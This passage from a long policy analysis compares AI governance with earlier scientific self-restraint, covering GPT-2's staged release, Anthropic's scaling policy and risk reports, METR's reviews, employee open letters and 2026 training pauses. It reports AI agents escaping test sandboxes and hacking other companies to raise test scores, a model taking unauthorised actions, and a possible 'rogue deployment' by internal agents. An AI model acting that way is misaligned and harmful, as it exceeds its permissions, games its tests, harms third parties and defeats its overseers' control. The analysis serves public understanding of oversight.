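Control rises from 0.18 after the first model to about 0.40 after the fifth, and then falls. If commitments grow faster, so that people keep only 70 percent of their freedom with each model, control peaks at about 0.18 after the second. People would then have to act knowing about a third of what there is to know.

This assumes that what people learn from one model remains true of the next. If a new model has abilities that earlier ones lacked, some of that knowledge becomes outdated.

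Because frontier AI arrives as a series of models, people have more than one chance to act. They can set conditions before each model and revise them afterwards, as NIH revised its guidelines. But NIH started with strict rules and relaxed them later, whereas AI developers would often have to tighten theirs, because precautions that were sufficient for one model may be too weak for a more capable one. Tightening rules is harder, since companies and customers will by then rely on the looser ones.

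### If institutions set the pace

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that institutions, more than the capability of the best models, will determine how quickly AI changes society. A new ability has little effect until companies turn it into products. Organizations then have to reorganize their work and learn when to trust those products, and hospitals, courts and banks have good reasons to do this slowly. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, even though the motors worked.

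If this is right, people who wait for a demonstration have much better prospects than the atomic scientists did. Years might pass between the first demonstration of an ability and its widespread use, as they did between the first recombinant bacteria and the first medicine made with them. Regulators could study particular uses and write rules for each. They would also have less reason to restrict research whose effects nobody yet understands.

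The argument is strongest for harms that depend on widespread adoption, such as lost jobs or bad medical decisions, and weaker for harms that a few people can cause without anyone's approval. A criminal group can use an open-weight model to attack browsers without waiting for hospitals to adopt it, and an AI company can use its own models to speed up its research without persuading any other institution to adopt them.

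People who disagree about the pace can still support some of the same measures. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) records agreement between defenders of the normal-technology view and members of the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. They agree that alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, is unsolved, and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They also support openness from developers, independent audits and government tracking of AI progress, and want to prevent AI systems from improving themselves unmonitored.

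## Withholding AI research and models, and setting conditions for release

AI developers have tried two methods that earlier scientists used on their own work. Some have withheld models or results, as the physicists did in 1940. Others have written rules that require stricter precautions for greater dangers, as the biologists did in 1976. A company can do either without persuading anyone outside it. Whether this changes anything depends on how soon competitors release something similar and whether anyone can hold the company to its rules.

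### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that could fluently continue almost any passage of English text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a paper describing the method but at first released only a small version of the model. It released larger versions one at a time over the next nine months.

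| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases a version with 124 million parameters |
| May | OpenAI releases a version with 355 million |
| 20 August | OpenAI releases a version with 774 million |
| 22 August | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, release their own version with 1.5 billion |
| 5 November | OpenAI releases its full model, also with 1.5 billion |

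The copy appeared 189 days after OpenAI's announcement. Gokaslan and Cohen built it with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google. OpenAI had withheld the finished model but not the method for building it, so people with some skill and enough computing time could reproduce it.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced his own copy in June but decided not to release it after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. His decision could not keep such a model private once Gokaslan and Cohen had released theirs, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse.

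OpenAI used the delay to work with outside researchers, who measured how convincing readers found GPT-2's text and tried to detect it automatically. In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. That finding does not show that the delay helped, because the model may have been too weak to do much harm.

### Why developers stopped publishing their methods

OpenAI withheld more about how it built later models. Its GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and methods. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition was the more pressing reason, though he expected safety to become more important.

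A developer worried only about safety would hold back dangerous results, publish harmless ones and show everything to trusted inspectors, while one worried only about competitors would hold back anything valuable, dangerous or not.

In 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic let METR see extensive private evidence but removed from the published account most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is consistent with a concern that AI is advancing too fast, a wish to stay ahead of competitors, or a mixture of the two.

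Szilard had to overcome physicists' desire for credit, which they gained by publishing. AI companies can profit from keeping their methods secret, so they need no agreement to do it. But a company that keeps its methods secret can still use them to build stronger models, and the secrecy leaves outsiders with less evidence for judging the danger.

### How much time a leader has

Ord argues that AI developers cannot leave safety research until last, because their key ideas would leak within about two years and rivals would be close behind. The history of the atomic bomb only partly supports the claim that leaked ideas let rivals follow closely. Soviet spies had very detailed information about the implosion bomb by October 1945, but the Soviet Union took almost four more years to test one, partly because it needed uranium and plants to process it.

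AI developers catch up much faster, within about three to seven months according to estimates for open-weight models. These figures measure how long others took to produce a finished model, not just to learn how to make one. They do not test Ord's estimate of leaks, because developers can also catch up by reading published work, training on a stronger model's answers or making the same discoveries themselves. Ord concedes that Soviet spying may have succeeded because of unusual circumstances, but AI companies could lose their lead even without spying.

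A leading developer may also be further ahead than its public models suggest. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by thezvi, reports that the difference on one index of ability was only about a month of progress, though thezvi suspects this is too low.

If making a new ability safe takes longer than the leading company's lead, the company must start before it has the ability, by at least the difference, to finish before rivals catch up. If the work takes 12 months and the lead is four, it must start at least eight months early. With a lead of two years it could wait until it had the model, but there is no evidence in the current figures that any company is that far ahead. Ord's conclusion therefore holds for AI, even if his estimate of leaks is wrong.

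### What Anthropic and Moonshot held back in 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is to last until the company's filters against misuse improve, and is separate from its decision to delay training its next model.

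Anthropic described its plans for such filters in 2024. Separate AI models scan each request, and each answer as the main model writes it, and can intervene if they detect something dangerous. Slower, more thorough checks follow. Staff also look for jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around the safeguards, and update the filters when they find one. Anthropic can loosen the limits for users it has vetted.

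A pause on release keeps the model away from criminals and from competitors who might train on its answers. But at the current pace of AI development, others may release a comparable model within months, possibly without similar filters. The pause can still be useful if Anthropic improves its filters or software developers fix security flaws in that time.

The pause does not stop Anthropic from using a new model internally. In August its staff were already using Model 2 heavily to write software and automate engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Internal use also carries risks. Earlier in 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to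 start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge.

Anthropic is testing a limit on internal use of its models. It will wait 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Amodei wants the whole industry to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to keep a dangerous skill out of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model by removing material about cyberattacks before training, and then released the model. It scored 81 percent on a hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent without the removal and 33 percent for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

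The removal cut what would have been a 57.5-point improvement by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. But it doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which might matter to an attacker who needs many steps in a row to succeed. Much of the skill probably came from general programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Because Moonshot published the weights, other people can train the missing material back in, as a user did with the viral sequences that Evo 2's developers had left out.

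### From biosafety levels to AI safety levels

Companies can also decide in advance what they must do before they build or release a model. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Biosafety levels work much like the containment levels in the NIH guidelines. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks.

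ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop biological or nuclear weapons, according to the summary in AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

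Biologists in 1976 could look up the precautions for an experiment before starting it, but AI developers learn much of what a model can do only after training it. By then the weights exist, and someone could steal them.

### How Anthropic's policy works now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. It names four kinds of dangerous ability.

| Ability | What a model could do | Part of Anthropic's plan |
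|---|---|---|
| Making known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use one | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Making new types of chemical or biological weapon | Replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats |
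| Sabotage | Misuse its access to sensitive systems in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' behaviour, its monitoring and the remaining risk |
| Automating research | Replace Anthropic's research staff, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Record and analyse all critical development work, and fund ambitious security research |

Anthropic applies the policy in these steps:

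1. It tests its models and judges whether any has one of these abilities.
2. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its public models and on any significantly riskier ones it uses internally. The report has to describe the safeguards, assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.
3. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the report and decide whether to go ahead. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.
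4. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that competitors' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report too.
5. If a model can automate research to the degree described in the policy, and the public report leaves out important evidence, an outside reviewer must see an almost complete version and publish an assessment.

The definition of automated research shows how hard it is to write such a rule. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider it crossed if the rate of AI progress doubled, automation was a likely cause, and further acceleration seemed likely. If developers normally used three times as much computing power each year and made their methods three times as efficient, the combined improvement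 would be ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

Under the July revision, this part of the test would not apply if AI sped up research enormously but other causes slowed progress by the same amount. Anthropic reasoned that the overall trend might then continue. But a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without meeting this part of the test.

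Anthropic also promises to delay development or deployment if necessary when it has a model that can automate research, but only in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are as good.

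Neither promise applies if rivals are close behind and some of them are careless, which may be the most likely situation because developers are only a few months apart. Anthropic writes that it would also strongly consider pausing in situations the promises don't cover.

### How Anthropic has revised its rules

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced some fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far from a threshold, and allowed up to six months between full assessments instead of three |
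| March 2025 | Added new thresholds, and dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below it |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Separated what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and introduced Risk Reports |
| April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
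| July 2026 | Revised the research threshold, and guaranteed the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite dropped its original promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. This argument from replaceability is somewhat plausible because developers are not far behind one another. But a rival could make the same argument, and then neither would stop.

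Amodei thinks good practices spread because companies compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own recruiting strategy, so his account is weak evidence of how much it changes other companies. The effect of company practices on law is easier to see. GovAI writes that company frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, much as the NIH guidelines did for local laws on recombinant DNA.

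NIH relaxed its rules after experts agreed that the standard laboratory bacterium was harmless. Anthropic has sometimes relaxed a rule because it came to think an ability was less dangerous, but it made the largest change because of its competitors. NIH also published proposed changes for comment and debated them in public, whereas Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company can publish them on the day they take effect.

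Anthropic has also broken its own rules. In 2024 it admitted finishing one set of tests three days late and leaving some basic techniques out of others, which could have made models look less capable than they were. A more serious lapse came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges between contractors and Anthropic's models over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in its Risk Report and revised the more favourable assessment it had given in February. The reporting rules therefore helped expose the failure, but nobody outside the company had stopped it.

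### METR's reviews of Anthropic

NIH could refuse funding to a laboratory that broke its rules, but METR, the outside body that has examined Anthropic most closely, can only publish its findings.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers had not intended. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had made this argument through a chain of eight claims, including that the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some forms of misalignment.

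Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

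In an earlier review of two models from 2025, METR had agreed that the risk of sabotage was low, also partly because the models' abilities were limited. That reason weakens as models become more capable. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but still considered the catastrophic risk low.

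Under the terms of the October review, METR could use only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could remove passages or block publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review's critical findings are some evidence that METR could speak candidly.

On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms for later work. It gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a report in Japanese by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

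Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued a month earlier that METR had too few staff, was too close to the company socially, and had only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The October terms address part of the objection, since Anthropic cannot easily suppress a report it cannot veto. But Anthropic still decides whether METR has access, whereas a laboratory that depended on federal grants could not dismiss NIH.

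### Auditors and the European Union

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 extends outside checks to more companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

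Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a deeper problem with auditing, which is that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a test because training taught it to pass that test. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but not whether passing them makes a model safe. NIH's committees also faced uncertainty, but they could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that others can develop better standards, which would be difficult if companies kept most of it secret from competitors.

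Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company cannot end this supervision by changing its policy, although it could decide not to sell in the European Union.

The Commission's authority over research is less certain. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. But some lawyers argue that the law exempts this kind of testing because it is research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

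| Body | Main power | What it can oversee |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, from 1976 | Withholding grants | Experiments in laboratories it funded, before they began |
| METR | Publishing criticism | Whatever the company agrees to show |
| Auditors under the White House accord | None in law | Internal controls, under standards due in January 2027 |
| European Commission | Fines and limits on sales | Models sold in Europe, with disputed authority over research |

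Amodei has asked for stronger outside control of his own industry. In June 2026 he wrote that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed" by governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November he also wanted governments to have the power to block training, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. NIH had similar power over the work it funded. No outside body yet routinely decides whether an AI company may train its next model.

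## Open letters, employee pressure and voluntary delay at AI companies

Researchers who want AI companies to slow down have had to persuade the companies or get governments to step in. They have published open letters since 2023. In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed one, and two of those companies paused some of their training. The order of events suggests that something other than the letter caused the pauses.

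### The letters of 2023 to 2025

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk. No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched an AI company that July. Most of the signers were not doing the work they wanted paused, unlike the biologists who asked for a moratorium in 1974.

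In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not commit them to any specific action. President Biden issued an order on AI oversight later that year, but Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

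Dario Amodei of Anthropic still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that nobody could have used the extra time well, because the models of that year were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is Collingridge's problem of acting before anyone knows enough. But governments could have spent six months preparing audits, incident reports or ways to verify a pause, none of which requires studying a dangerous model. Three years later, Amodei signed a letter describing such tools as still missing.

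In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies, as The Hill reported. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise not to disparage it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had refused, although he expected to lose his shares. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found few specific allegations in what the group told the press.

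OpenAI had already abandoned the agreements in May 2024, after journalists reported them, so the letter did not cause that change. In September 2025 California passed a law that protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks to government officials or their managers. The letter may have drawn legislators' attention to the problem, but many other people were campaigning for AI regulation by then.

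The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, but no government imposed a ban.

### Staff letters on military AI

Employees have sometimes had more success when asking their own company to give something up. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with machine learning. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out technologies designed to cause harm, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. In February 2025 Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

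A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to loosen their limits on military use. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to refuse too. They wrote that officials were exploiting each company's fear that its rival would agree first, and that this could work only if "none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

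The signers correctly saw that the problem was the Pentagon's ability to replace one supplier with another. But employees cannot promise what their executives will do. Within days OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which OpenAI said ruled out domestic mass surveillance. Google was still negotiating in late April, when hundreds of its AI researchers asked its chief executive to refuse classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

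### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July 2026 employees of rival companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter with far broader support inside the industry. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

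The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said they did not want a pause but did want to be able to slow down later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By 2 August it had 1,324, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask from the first evening:

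| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Trask took the employee counts from LinkedIn. They presumably include many people who do no research, so the share among researchers was probably higher.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". OpenAI also signed a letter that Microsoft had organised that same month to defend open-weight models. Nobody can control how fast these models spread after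 their release.

This letter was public and had executives' support, unlike Szilard's secret petition of 1945, which his superiors obstructed. The letter's signers also asked for much less than Szilard, who wanted to restrict a weapon that the government was about to use. They wanted the means to slow down later.

The modest request probably explains much of the support. People could sign whether or not they thought a slowdown was already necessary, and whatever they believed about the worst risks. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers could not have said much more without losing important signers. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that they had played down the danger. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of destroying civilization, officials would close it at once.

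### Could the companies just stop?

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the signers were asking for help they did not need. "They could just stop," he wrote. The signers had already answered this by pointing to the competitive pressure on every company and country.

Whether that is a good answer depends on what the companies want. Suppose two equally matched companies each get a benefit of 4 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 0 if only they slow down. Suppose also that a company gets 5 from racing alone, because winning is worth more to it than safety. If it thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q*, it can expect:

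Slowing down: 4*q*

Racing: 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 3*q*

Racing is better for every *q*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company races even though both would prefer that neither did. Inspectors who only report what a rival is doing cannot change this, so the companies need a law or some other penalty for racing.

If a company gets only 3 from racing alone, racing is worth 2 + *q*, and slowing down is better when *q* is above two-thirds. The company will then slow down once it is confident enough that its rival will, so trustworthy inspection may be enough. The signers' statements fit this second case better, but a company that wanted to win at any cost would have reason to make the same statements.

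Competition law limits what rivals can agree to, so even companies that trust one another may be unable to make a deal. Amodei therefore expects that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, thinks the US government already has the tools to require American companies to slow down and would need almost no preparation to use them. If so, what the letter requested matters mainly for an agreement with China, where the United States would need a way to check compliance.

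### The incident a week earlier

On 21 July, a week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies. One of them, Hugging Face, had detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI realised that its test was responsible. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, found that the agents had been trying to raise their test scores, not pursuing a longer-term scheme.

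Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He said on a podcast that companies might have to slow AI development to give society time to strengthen its defences.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a way to coordinate a pause |
| 9 July | The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 |
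| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |
| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his first essay on slowing down |

The letter's main ideas were older than the disclosure. It was about automated research, the subject of Anthropic's call in June, and did not mention hacking. Judging from the dates, the organisers had probably begun before 21 July, since a week would have been a short time to agree on wording and collect more than 1,100 signatures from rival companies. Even if the letter was already circulating, many people may have signed it only because the incident alarmed them.

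People inside and outside the industry called for a slowdown in June and early July, before the disclosure, which contradicts the strictest version of the "only after" view. They had already had some warning, since Anthropic revealed in April that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. The companies' training pauses, however, fit the "only after" view well.

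OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. An AI commentator known as Roon, who had signed the letter as an OpenAI employee, called the pauses a possible "success story", but hoped that next time companies would slow down before losing control of anything.

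The incidents explain the pauses better than the letter does. By 29 July, the day after the letter appeared, Altman had said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause, and the signers had not asked any company to pause. The incidents also gave both companies specific problems to fix. OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to alert its security staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of each company deciding for itself.

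### What the US government did

Before the letter appeared, the Trump administration had restricted some models because of what they could do. Besides its order to Anthropic, it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials were therefore willing to act on evidence about a particular model but were much slower to build the general system the signers wanted.

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". About the same time, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the July incident. Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive, explained Congress's inaction by saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." A defender of the "only after" view could cite his remark.

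Trump's position then softened a little. That month his administration agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and on 29 September it persuaded the companies to sign the voluntary White House accord. The hotline comes closest to what the signers requested because it is international, but neither government can use it to slow AI development. VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

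AI executives had also lost some of Washington's trust. Amodei attended the September gathering with Trump without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on 8 October. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes one official complaining that the company had been "hiding the ball". Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once it finished its reviews. Senator Bernie Moreno separately accused Amodei of "panic-inducing commentary". The atomic scientists gained an audience in 1945 partly because the public admired what they had built, but a recent poll found that most Americans think AI is bad for society.

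### Amodei's proposals

In September 2026 Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been helping to build its successors since about that summer, and this had made progress much faster. The July incident had also convinced him that a group of more capable agents that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet.

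He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic could do only the first on its own, and did so through its arrangement with METR.

By November he was proposing legislation. He suggested risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and the 60-to-90-day wait before a new model may help to build the next one, which would limit how fast AI could improve AI. Governments could also block models whose abilities had grown faster than their safeguards.

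Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that it would deprive people of AI's benefits and let authoritarian states get ahead, and that companies can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he ever came to believe otherwise.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) presents the AI Futures Project's opposite view. Its members think that making the risks very small would probably require an international agreement, because it would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail.

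Other leaders made related proposals on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before passing each limit. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the British prime minister's call for a global agreement that people must always control AI.

### How much time the delays buy

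Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. No incident prompted the decision, so it is a better example of acting early than the summer's pauses.

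Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The AI Futures Project estimated how much this and two other measures would postpone various milestones:

| Measure | What it postpones | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
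| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

By this estimate, a 42-day delay postpones danger by only about two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay. Anthropic's other research continues, so when training starts the company can use the findings its staff and models have produced in the meantime. Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, since a six-week delay may erase much of a company's commercial lead while hardly affecting when anyone builds a dangerous system. The estimate leaves out the benefit of better security, which could prevent a theft even without a delay.

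A waiting period does more because it delays the use of every new model in building the next one. Suppose a new model lets a company do research 50 percent faster than the old one. During a 14-day wait, the company keeps using the old model and completes work that would have taken 9.3 days with the new one. It therefore loses 4.7 days per model, or 28 days over six models. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 7 days each time, so the rule slows companies more when AI is speeding up their work more.

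The estimates are uncertain. The figures for the shorter wait assume that it stays in force the whole time AI is automating research, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. The figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

### The charge of regulatory capture

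David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that big laboratories can afford the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but the makers of many small, specialised models cannot.

This is a reasonable objection to a law that covers everyone, but Amodei proposed his rules for frontier models. Whether the objection applies therefore depends largely on how a law defines those models. Safety advocates also answer that small models can be dangerous, especially those anyone can download and alter.

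Amodei's views on state law also count against the charge. Companies that want to limit regulation often ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws. Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). But in October Anthropic was promoting a bill that would have overridden some state laws, which weakens this defence. One of its policy officials later retreated from parts of the bill.

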